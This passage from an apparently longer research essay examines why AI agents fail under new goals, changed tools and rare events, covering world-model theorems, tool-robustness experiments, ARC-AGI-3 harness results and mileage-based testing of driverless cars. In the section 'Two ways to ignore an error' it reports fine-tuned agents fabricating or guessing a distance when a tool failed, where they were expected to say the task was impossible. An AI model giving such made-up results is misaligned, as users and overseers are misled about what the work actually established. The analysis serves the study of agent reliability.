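So no training method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions unless its data and built-in assumptions together determine the causal structure. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy after any of these interventions. But the theorem does not show that an agent needs a full causal model to handle the shifts it will probably meet. No existing agent withstands every possible intervention, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that withstands fewer of them to have learned less. The theorem also shows only that someone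 could extract a causal model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent consults one when it decides.

### New goals and long plans

An agent may also face new goals in familiar surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem for this case in *General agents contain world models*. Here a *world model* is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

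The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, then anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

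The method is to make the agent choose between two goals when it cannot achieve both. Its first action shows which goal is more likely to succeed. For example, an agent might have to bet on whether an unreliable tool will work more than six times in ten. A series of such bets shows how reliable the tool is.

With 50-step goals and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a maximum error of 11 percentage points when estimating a 50% probability. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the possible error is about 0.7 percentage points, seven times the probability. An agent could therefore be very competent by this standard and still treat the event as impossible. This matters for premise 2 because web-scale data cover rare events thinly, and good general performance does not prove that an agent has learned about them.

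Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception and need no world model. Richens and colleagues showed this by constructing an agent that is optimal for every goal requiring an immediate result, whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. An image classifier can therefore succeed without a world model, but an agent that has to plan a long repair needs one to succeed reliably.

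In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents performed well on average on long goals. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random. The assumption that every state is reachable still excludes irreversible mistakes, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

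Handling new goals takes less causal knowledge than handling new surroundings. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly with the transition probabilities without knowing which of two variables that change at the same moment affects the other. Such an agent could do well on every task in a familiar system but fail once an engineer changed one of those variables.

### Can web data supply a causal model?

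Web text is passive data in the sense that a model training on it does not choose what happens. But much of the text describes interventions. A repair log may record that an engineer emptied the memory and the jobs still failed. That one sentence is evidence against the first world in the example, whereas a million ordinary log entries would not be. Scientific papers, bug reports and recipes also describe what people changed and what happened next. So a language model may still be able to learn causes by reading, even though they cannot be learned from passive observation.

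Some evidence suggests that training on passive records can produce a usable model of how the records arose. Richens and Everitt discuss a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. However, Othello has fixed rules and a small board. Foundation models also score well on tests of causal reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether they work out the answers or repeat causal statements from their training data.

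Reports of experiments also cover some systems much better than others. The web has many accounts of people freeing memory on common types of server, but perhaps none for a particular company's private system. General knowledge can suggest likely causes of a problem on that system, but the agent may have to run its own experiment to decide between them. Such an experiment carries little risk on a test server, but experimenting on a motorway is often unacceptable.

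Even a perfect causal model would not cover everything in an open environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that an agent needs causal knowledge to be fully robust to changes in a fixed set of variables. The theorem does not cover changes to the set itself, or to the agent's goals or available decisions. Suppose the company installs a security scanner that stops any job it flags as suspicious. An agent that knew exactly how memory and failures affected each other would still have no variable for the scanner.

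### The parameter coverage ceiling

Wang and colleagues, whose definition of out-of-distribution inputs compares them with each stage of training, argue that some inputs are beyond any adjustment of a model's parameters. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, $L$ a measure of error, and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error. If $\Theta$ is the set of parameter settings that developers could feasibly reach from $\theta$, the model can cover the inputs

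$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \text{some } \theta' \in \Theta \text{ gives } \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x), y)] \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

Wang and colleagues call this set the *parameter coverage ceiling* and place two kinds of input beyond it. The first is questions whose answers depend on information that is neither in the parameters nor in the data available at deployment, such as yesterday's news or a private document. The second is problems that need more exact computation than any feasible parameters provide, such as multiplying long numbers or formally verifying a proof.

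The paper's abstract describes the ceiling as proved, but the main text gives only an "argument sketch". According to the paper, a rigorous version would have to define which parameter settings are feasible and which data count as available at deployment.

The first class is hard to dispute, because even a very large model cannot reliably state a fact that it never received and cannot infer. This limit comes from missing information, so developers can reduce it by training on newer data. It is also less relevant to the lane closure, where the car can get much of the missing information by looking.

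The claim about exact computation is much weaker. The definition lets the parameters differ for each input, and for any single multiplication there is a setting that gives the right answer. Finding one setting that works for all multiplications is difficult, but the formula does not require it. Whether multiplication lies beyond the ceiling therefore depends almost entirely on the word "feasible", which is undefined.

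As evidence, Wang and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Dziri and colleagues in which networks failed at exact operations beyond a modest size. They also mention mathematical limits on circuits, without specifying any. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of consecutive operations before it produces its next word. But a model that writes out its working gets another pass through the network with every word. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes roughly a thousand small steps. If the model made independent errors at a rate of one step in 1,000, the final answer would be right 37% of the time. At one in 100,000, it would be right 99% of the time. The problem is therefore reliability rather than an absolute barrier, although a calculator would still use less computation and be safer.

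Wang and colleagues can reply that they count writing out intermediate steps as part of an agent's strategy, not as part of the model. Their claim then holds only for models that answer immediately, and the strongest models no longer tackle hard problems that way. The proofs these models have recently produced also make it hard to maintain that formal reasoning itself is out of reach.

### What tools add

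A system can handle more inputs if it has documents to search, tools to run and people to consult. Wang and colleagues define its reach as the inputs that the model can handle by itself, plus those for which some sequence of calls to these resources, perhaps combined with the model, gives an acceptable answer. This reach always includes what the model can handle alone, and it is larger whenever the resources supply something the model lacks. Wang and colleagues call this result "tautological by design" and say that the substance lies in the choice of resources.

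The definition requires only that a successful sequence of calls exists, not that the agent finds it. An agent with a search engine can in principle reach every published fact, but it may fail to detect that its knowledge is out of date, or it may rely on the wrong page. Wang and colleagues concede that retrieval can return the wrong documents, that tools can give incorrect outputs, and that errors can compound over several steps. They reply that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output, whereas a model's confident mistake leaves nothing to inspect. Inspection helps if it happens before the agent's output takes effect, as when an engineer reviews a patch before release, but it doesn't help a passenger whose car has already turned into a closed lane.

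The definition also does not account for time. With a capable person on call, almost every lane closure falls within the system's reach, because the person could tell the car what to do. But this help is useful only if the car requests it early enough and can wait safely for the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest searching, checking and consulting only when the system detects an unfamiliar input. They argue that accuracy matters more than speed in medicine, finance, law and science, but they do not list driving. Under their proposal, a car would also not request help if it failed to detect that a closure was unfamiliar.

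## What happens when an agent's tools, rules or surroundings change

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks without a mistake, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step, or about 99.99% if the tasks had 1,000 steps.

This arithmetic assumes, wrongly for most agents, that mistakes are independent, are equally likely at every step, and always make the task fail. Long tasks can therefore be harder or easier than it predicts. One mistake can make the next more likely by taking the agent into a situation that its training data doesn't cover. But an agent can also notice a mistake and repair it.

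### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a robot learns to clear a table by imitating recorded demonstrations, and the people in the recordings never knock over a cup. In scenes like the recorded ones, the robot makes a wrong movement with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. If it knocks over a cup at step $t$, it faces a puddle of coffee that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case everything it does from then on is wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most

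$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the number of wrong steps. If mistakes never led the agent into unfamiliar situations, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the performance gap between an imitator and the expert it copies can grow with the square of the task's length.

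A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and train again. If the robot spilled coffee, for example, a person would show it how to wipe the table. The error rate $\epsilon$ then applies to the situations the robot itself brings about, so it makes about $\epsilon T$ mistakes. If an expert could recover from any one of them with an added penalty of at most $u$, the total added penalty is at most about $u\epsilon T$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

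The method takes a lot of an expert's time and requires letting a half-trained agent make real mistakes. It also helps little with mistakes that cannot be undone, because $u$ can then be as large as the cost of failing the whole task.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra argued in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that an agent's loss need not grow with the square of the task's length, even without an expert's corrections. They analysed whole tasks instead of single steps. If the agent departs from the expert's behaviour at any point in a fraction $\delta$ of tasks, and failing a task adds at most $R$ to the loss, the expected loss is at most $\delta R$, however long the task is. The older quadratic bound is the worst case, in which $\delta$ is as large as $\epsilon T$ and $R$ as large as $T$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate per step and $T$ is the number of steps.

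A neural network uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns from one step can help at others. Foster and colleagues proved that if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, $\delta$ can depend on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the set of possible policies, but not on $T$. This explains how imitation can work for long tasks. However, the theorem assumes that new tasks resemble the demonstrated ones. If somebody replaces the china cups with paper ones that crumple, the robot may face an unfamiliar situation from the first step.

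The ability to repair mistakes can matter as much as the ability to avoid them. If the agent notices and corrects a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of completing the task is

$$\left(1-\epsilon(1-r)\right)^T.$$

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task, correcting nine out of ten mistakes raises its chance of success from 37% to 90%, as much as making a tenth as many mistakes would. But the agent has to respond to signs that something has gone wrong, and some kinds of training discourage this.

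### A small agent in a sandbox

Lv and colleagues tested how agents respond when their tools change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use 12 simple tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. To locate a place from its phone number, for example, the agent had to get the name from one tool and pass it to another that returned the coordinates. Each task took one to six steps. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model could not answer from memory.

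The researchers trained two versions of the model. One learned by supervised fine-tuning, which meant imitating worked solutions. The other learned by reinforcement learning, which meant attempting tasks and receiving a reward that depended mostly on whether the final answer was right. The researchers used 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples. With the tools unchanged, the original model answered 29% of the test questions correctly, the supervised version 82% and the reinforcement learning version 91%.

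Lv and colleagues then made changes at four levels. *Perception* covers understanding the request and the tools' descriptions, *interaction* covers responding to what the tools return, and *reasoning* covers working out new rules and sequences. *Internalization* covers applying the same method to a new subject and recognising impossible tasks. The table gives percentage accuracy at the end of training. Where they changed one tool at a time, it gives the average over those tools.

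| Level | Change | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Request worded vaguely or indirectly | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| | Request buried in irrelevant text | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| | Tool renamed with synonyms | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| | Tool renamed with a random code | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| | Familiar tool name given a different function | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Interaction | Results in a new format | 82.2 | 90.5 |
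| | Tool returns nothing, but another would work | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| | Tool returns an error, but another would work | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| | Error message names a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| | Error message gives a corrected value | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| Reasoning | Price rule changed | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| | Shortcut tool added | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| | Order of the tools reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalization | Same tasks with medical facilities | 59.2 | 87.8 |

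When one tool changed, the score still covered all 880 tasks, including those that did not need that tool. Many of these drops therefore understate the effect on the tasks that did need it.

Superficial changes, such as a new format for results, did little harm. The supervised version did much worse when a tool's name no longer matched its function, which suggests that it had learned to choose tools partly by name. The reinforcement-learning version handled most changes to the tools better, but not changes to the request. Irrelevant text lowered its performance by 30 percentage points, compared with only 7 for the supervised version, so reinforcement learning was not more robust in general.

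Both versions lost more than half their accuracy when the order of the tools was reversed. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to the name. In the test, each lookup ran the other way. The tool descriptions stated the new order, but both versions often still followed the old one.

Lv and colleagues say that the agents became less robust as training continued. Their results support this for the agent trained with reinforcement learning. When a familiar name had a different function, this agent kept 89% of its normal accuracy early in training and 75% at the end. The supervised version became less robust early on, then partly recovered. The original model, whose normal accuracy was much lower, kept 71% of it in the same test. Supervised training reduced this share to 53% by step 200, but it recovered to 61% by step 800.

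### Two ways to ignore an error

The two versions also failed differently when a necessary tool stopped working and had no substitute. The right response was to say the task was impossible. When the distance calculator returned an error, the supervised version reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres, as if the tool had supplied it. The reinforcement version acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then in some cases assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer.

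Lv and colleagues trace both habits to the training. In the worked solutions, every tool call succeeded, so the supervised version could do well in training without checking whether a call had worked. It sometimes kept to its original plan even after an error message showed what to change. The reinforcement version had to use the tools' outputs to earn its reward, but every training task had an answer, so guessing could occasionally earn the reward for a correct answer and declining never could.

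Changing the price rule produced a stranger error. The tool for ticket prices now returned a tenth of the full price, and for one place it returned 18.8. The supervised version correctly wrote the full price as 18.8 divided by 0.1, but gave the answer as 94 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, the old rate for children's tickets, gives 94, so the model had copied the new rule but produced the result of an old one.

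The formula for $r$ does not capture one reason agents fail to recover from errors like these. The agent's history contained a message that would have let it recover, but its policy gave that message too little weight.

### Training on disturbances

To make the supervised version more robust, Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of its training examples with altered ones. Some contained unexpected replies from tools, followed by the right correction. Others contained an error that made the task impossible, followed by a refusal. In the rest, the tools had new names and reworded descriptions.

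Training with the disturbed examples worked very well on the disturbances tested. The agent declined 99.6% of the tasks that a broken tool had made impossible, up from 0.2% with ordinary training. When a familiar name had a different function, its loss of accuracy fell from about 50% to 4%. Lv and colleagues also report large gains when the agent was redirected to another tool and when the tools' order was reversed, but the size of these gains is uncertain because the starting figures differ from those in their detailed results.

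The researchers also trained on each kind of disturbed example separately. Training on impossible tasks raised refusals to 99.2% but barely helped with redirections. Training on unexpected replies nearly eliminated the losses from redirections but left refusals at 1.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the relevant kind of change, which somebody has to foresee. However, training with renamed tools also made the agent much better at coping with a reversed order. This suggests that training on some disturbances teaches a more general habit, in this case reading the descriptions.

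A 7-billion-parameter model with 12 tools is useful for finding the causes of failures because Lv and colleagues controlled all of its fine-tuning data, so they could add refusals and measure the result. Nobody outside a leading laboratory could do the same for that laboratory's models. The small model cannot show how often today's best agents fail, since they are far larger and have trained on a much greater variety of tools. Lv and colleagues found the same patterns when they replaced the distance calculator with a real mapping service and trained both versions again, so the failures are not just a product of the artificial setting.

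The study is better evidence about the effects of narrow fine-tuning than about the limits of pretraining. The original model declined 12% of the tasks that a broken tool had made impossible, but after supervised training it declined almost none. When the order of the tools was reversed, the original model kept 69% of its accuracy, while each fine-tuned version kept 48%. The fine-tuned versions still gave more correct answers overall, but they had lost some of the original model's flexibility.

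### What an agent forgets while it learns

Developers rarely know every task that an agent will face, so they need to know which training tasks least harm its performance on other tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and four text-based environments. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that meets a customer's requirements. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in SciWorld, it carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory.

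The researchers first gave the model some basic competence in these environments. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in all four. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed, with the training environment in bold.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
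| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

The model improved greatly in whichever environment it trained on and got worse in all the others. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, harmed performance in the laboratory environment less than training on household chores did, even though chores and experiments involve similar actions.

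Liu and colleagues suggest that training in an environment preserves an agent's general ability better if the agent must process a lot of information at each step and plan many steps ahead. SciWorld and Sokoban scored fairly high on both measures. But four environments are too few to establish this, and the measure of planning is crude. It uses the average length of an attempt and counts every failure as 50 steps, so an environment may appear to need more planning only because the model fails there more often.

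They tested the idea about information directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training attempts. In a household task, for instance, the description might mention a monitor displaying a shopping page. Performance in other environments was higher than after training without the added text in 11 of 15 comparisons, lower in three and the same in one. For example, one version of the model completed 24.8% of WebShop tasks after training in Sokoban with the added text, and 15.0% after training without it. It had completed 34.4% before training, and in 14 of the 15 comparisons the model trained with irrelevant text still performed worse than it had before training.

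Imitating examples before reinforcement learning helped the model keep its performance in the environments the examples came from, which were ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. After later training in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model that had imitated examples, and from 34.4% to 15.0% in the one that had not. The examples did not cover Sokoban. After later training on household chores, success in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.8% in the model that had imitated examples, but rose slightly, from 12.5% to 14.0%, in the one that had not.

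Having the model reason in writing before each action also helped, although not always in the training environment. One version trained on household chores completed slightly more of them without written reasoning (77% instead of 73%), but far fewer WebShop tasks (0.8% instead of 15.2%). Leaving out the reasoning lowered performance in 13 of 17 comparisons across environments. A model that goes straight from an observation to an action can learn shortcuts that fit one environment but are of little use in another.

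### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come with no instructions, is a much harder test of whether an agent can handle new surroundings. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent has to find out by experiment what the coloured shapes are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

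There are $16^{4096}$, or about $10^{4932}$, possible grids. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the test, keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. The score compares how many actions the agent takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

The best models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's early review, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in the official test, at 7.8%.

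Part of the problem was the harness, the program around the model. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to begin its analysis again at each step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older parts of a long history, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

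ARC Prize replied that it uses the same set-up for every developer to keep comparisons fair. Later results include both kinds of harness. The table combines GPT-6 Astra's scores at its highest reasoning setting, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the December results from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
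|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The standard harness in these tests let a model choose which notes to keep, but those notes were a poor substitute for its full reasoning. Keeping the reasoning also cut the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on the test from \$26,000 to about \$17,000. Other harnesses have had equally large effects. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%.

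Low scores on new tasks can therefore reflect limits on what an agent can remember as well as on what its model can learn. The harness determines how much of the history $h_t$ reaches the policy, and an agent that has lost the record of its failed experiments will tend to repeat them. One of the prize-winning entries that Faisal describes gives the model a complete record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code.

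### Building a world model during the task

The winning systems worked out each game's rules while playing, so they did not need to have seen them in training. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes a program to represent how the game works. The harness checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and the model revises the program when they disagree. The model can test plans on the program before acting in the game. With two Claude models, this system scored 99% on the public games.

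GPT-6 Astra did something similar without such a program around it. According to ARC Prize, it represented each game as a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

This answers part of the argument from coverage. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks must have a world model, and web-scale data cannot contain a model of an unpublished game. But an agent can build one while playing if pretraining and later training have taught it how to investigate. The training data then needs to cover the general method of forming and testing hypotheses, and the web and other training tasks contain many examples of that method.

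The games also suit this method unusually well. A wrong guess wastes only a few extra actions, so the agent can experiment freely. The game waits while the agent thinks, and the agent receives a list of every legal action. Developers can also practise on the public games, which have the same format as the hidden ones but different rules.

An agent in charge of a company's live database has much less freedom to experiment than one playing a game. The loss involved in recovering from a mistake ($u$ in the earlier notation) is a few moves in the game, but could be the whole database at the company.

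ARC-AGI-3 also does not test for one of the main weaknesses that Lv and colleagues found. People can solve every game in it, so an agent never has to conclude that a task is impossible. Always trying to finish is ideal for these games, but it led the small agent in the sandbox to invent distances. Although a score of 100% is excellent evidence that the best agents can learn new rules, it does not show whether they can recognise when a task is impossible.

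In a game, an agent can also see whether it is making progress, if only because it reaches the next level. Much professional work provides no such signal. If an agent has to judge its own report and rates a weak draft above a better one, it has no reason to revise the weak draft, and more time to check will not necessarily help. The next observation in a game would soon reveal such a mistake, but the flaws in a report may go unnoticed until somebody relies on it.

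## Why rare events are hard to learn from and to test for

Premise 4 is that an agent's operators cannot find or catch all of its failures before they do harm. To find a failure in advance, developers have to come across it in their data, on a test drive or in simulation, which gets harder the rarer the failure is. In driving, the clearest case, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the death rate on American roads at about one per 100 million miles.

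### The curse of rarity

Engineers often talk about the "long tail" of driving without defining it. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) proposed a more exact account, in which safety-critical events are so rare, and driving scenes vary in so many ways, that most driving data contain almost no information about those events. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) added that rarity alone causes the problem, whether or not the distribution has a long tail in the statistical sense.

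A network learns through small adjustments to its parameters. For each clip in a batch, the training program calculates which way every parameter should move, then averages the results across the batch. Suppose one clip in a million shows a child running into the road, and each of these clips pushes a certain parameter up by 1. Ordinary clips push it up or down by 1 at random, so their pushes cancel out on average. The average push is then one millionth, all of it from the clips of a child running into the road.

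In a batch of $n$ clips, the random noise in this average is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes a trillion clips to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. If developers could eliminate the random pushes from ordinary clips, a million clips would be enough.

Liu and Feng proved a general version. If rare events make up a share $p$ of the data, the variance of the usual gradient estimate is at least $1/p$ times that of an estimate that uses only the rare events. The proof assumes that the gradients from ordinary events average to zero, and that individual gradients are about as large for ordinary events as for rare ones. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption most plausible at the start of training, but the first is doubtful then because the model still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving. Later in training, the second assumption may fail, because the clips the model handles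 badly probably produce larger gradients. The actual increase in variance may therefore be well below a factor of $1/p$, although Liu and Feng expect it to be severe even when the assumptions hold only roughly.

In safety-critical perception, the imbalance between common and rare examples reportedly often exceeds a million to one, while the usual methods of rebalancing data cope with about a thousand to one. A model needs examples of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show how to avoid a crash. Most of a crash recording may also be uneventful. As a self-driving car improves, it produces fewer failures to learn from.

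The theorem covers what a model can learn from a given set of data, but not what it already knows. Liu and Feng list foundation models among the possible remedies and note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours. A model that has learned from web video how children move may need very few clips of them in the road. Such prior knowledge does not shorten road testing, because the tester still has to wait for a child to appear.

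### How many miles it takes

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a driverless car would have to travel to demonstrate its safety. If a car fails with probability $F$ in each mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-F)^n$. Once this chance is down to 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than $F$. Setting $(1-F)^n = 0.05$ gives

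$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $n$ is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate, or to show that it is lower than human drivers'.

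| Aim (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than people's, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below people's (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, so it is now feasible to test injury rates from miles driven, which looked hopeless in 2016. But most of those miles could only be driven once the cars were carrying passengers, so any failure found this way may already have hurt somebody.

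Showing that a car can handle one particular hazard takes even more driving. Suppose a car meets an overturned lorry once in ten million miles, and its operators want to show with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1% of these encounters. They need $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99$, or about 300, encounters without a failure, which would take about three billion miles. In 200 million miles the car would meet about 20 overturned lorries. Handling all 20 correctly would show only that it fails less than 14% of the time.

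If there are a thousand hazards this rare, the car meets one of them every 10,000 miles. Three million miles then provide 300 encounters, enough to show that it fails in fewer than 1% of them overall. It could still fail every time at one of the thousand, because that hazard would account for only 0.1% of the encounters. Operators can therefore bound the total harm from rare hazards long before they can find each weakness. The total may be what matters to a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars at all, but it is less reassuring if the car always mishandles a hazard as serious as a child in the road.

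### Why an update weakens the evidence

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, states this assumption in his defence of the RAND argument. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and every new version needs some road testing.

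One reason for such caution is that a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations. Retraining it to handle lane closures can change what it does at crossings, and nobody can tell how by inspecting the parameters. If Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars received new software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Even with no crashes, that would be just enough to show that the version crashes less often than people do, and far too little to draw any conclusion about deaths.

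Discarding all the earlier miles would be wasteful, though, if the new version is probably no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much the old evidence should count. In its example, the software stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. The operators want to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Beforehand, they are 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Many sets of beliefs fit these figures, and the method uses whichever gives the claim least support.

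With 200 clean scenarios in summer, the operators can be 84.4% confident of their claim. Another 1,000 clean scenarios from the previous winter raise this to about 89.9%, which is about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would add. Collecting more winter scenarios soon stops helping. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Weather records can support the belief that summer is easier, but it is harder to say what would justify 90% confidence that a retrained network is no worse in any situation that matters.

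*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes that operators also use evidence other than road tests, such as checks on the car's separate safety systems. This can reduce the mileage needed to an achievable amount, but only if the other evidence already justifies a good deal of confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another option, releasing the cars in stages so that safe driving by a few supports the case for releasing more.

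### Estimating what nobody has seen

Mileage calculations apply to failures that somebody has named. Statisticians can also estimate how often something unnamed will turn up, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Take an invented log of 200 incidents in which a driverless car needed help:

| Kind of incident | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Cones out of line | 61 |
| Double-parked van | 48 |
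| Worker's hand signals | 37 |
| Emergency vehicle | 24 |
| Flooded road | 12 |
| Traffic lights not working | 6 |
| Twelve other kinds | 1 each |

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of incidents. Here it is $12/200$, or 6%.

This is because twelve of the 200 incidents were the only one of their kind, so an incident picked at random has a 6% chance of being unlike the other 199. If the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, the next incident has about the same chance of being a kind not seen before. If the fleet moves to a new city, the estimate no longer applies.

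Kinds of incident can be missing from the log even when the estimate is low. If every kind in the log had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but a kind that makes up 1% of incidents has a 13% chance of not appearing in a log of 200. The estimate also does not measure severity. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that rare events with serious consequences can matter as much for safety as frequent, milder ones.

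The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. If the twelve single incidents all involved objects in the road, an analyst could group them as one kind, and the estimate would drop to zero. Dividing every kind by weather and time of day would raise it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing their 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 states. With a still finer division, they estimated that about 95% of what a device would meet in use fell in states with fewer than five examples. However, a model that handles neighbouring states alike does not need five examples of each. A sensible analyst would treat two incidents as different kinds only if they need different fixes.

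Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Developers who check the Good–Turing estimate after every test, and stop as soon as it looks low enough, tend to stop on a lucky streak. The paper's method stays valid however often developers check.

The method Li and colleagues use works like a series of bets. Suppose developers want evidence that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10% per session. A gambler starts with one dollar and multiplies it by 1.1 after each session without a new kind of failure, and by 0.1 after each session with one. If the chance is really 10% or more, the bets do not make money on average, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most one in 20. Reaching \$20 is therefore evidence, at the 95% level, that the chance has fallen below 10%.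 Li and colleagues spread the money over many bet sizes and starting times because an agent's early tests turn up many new failures.

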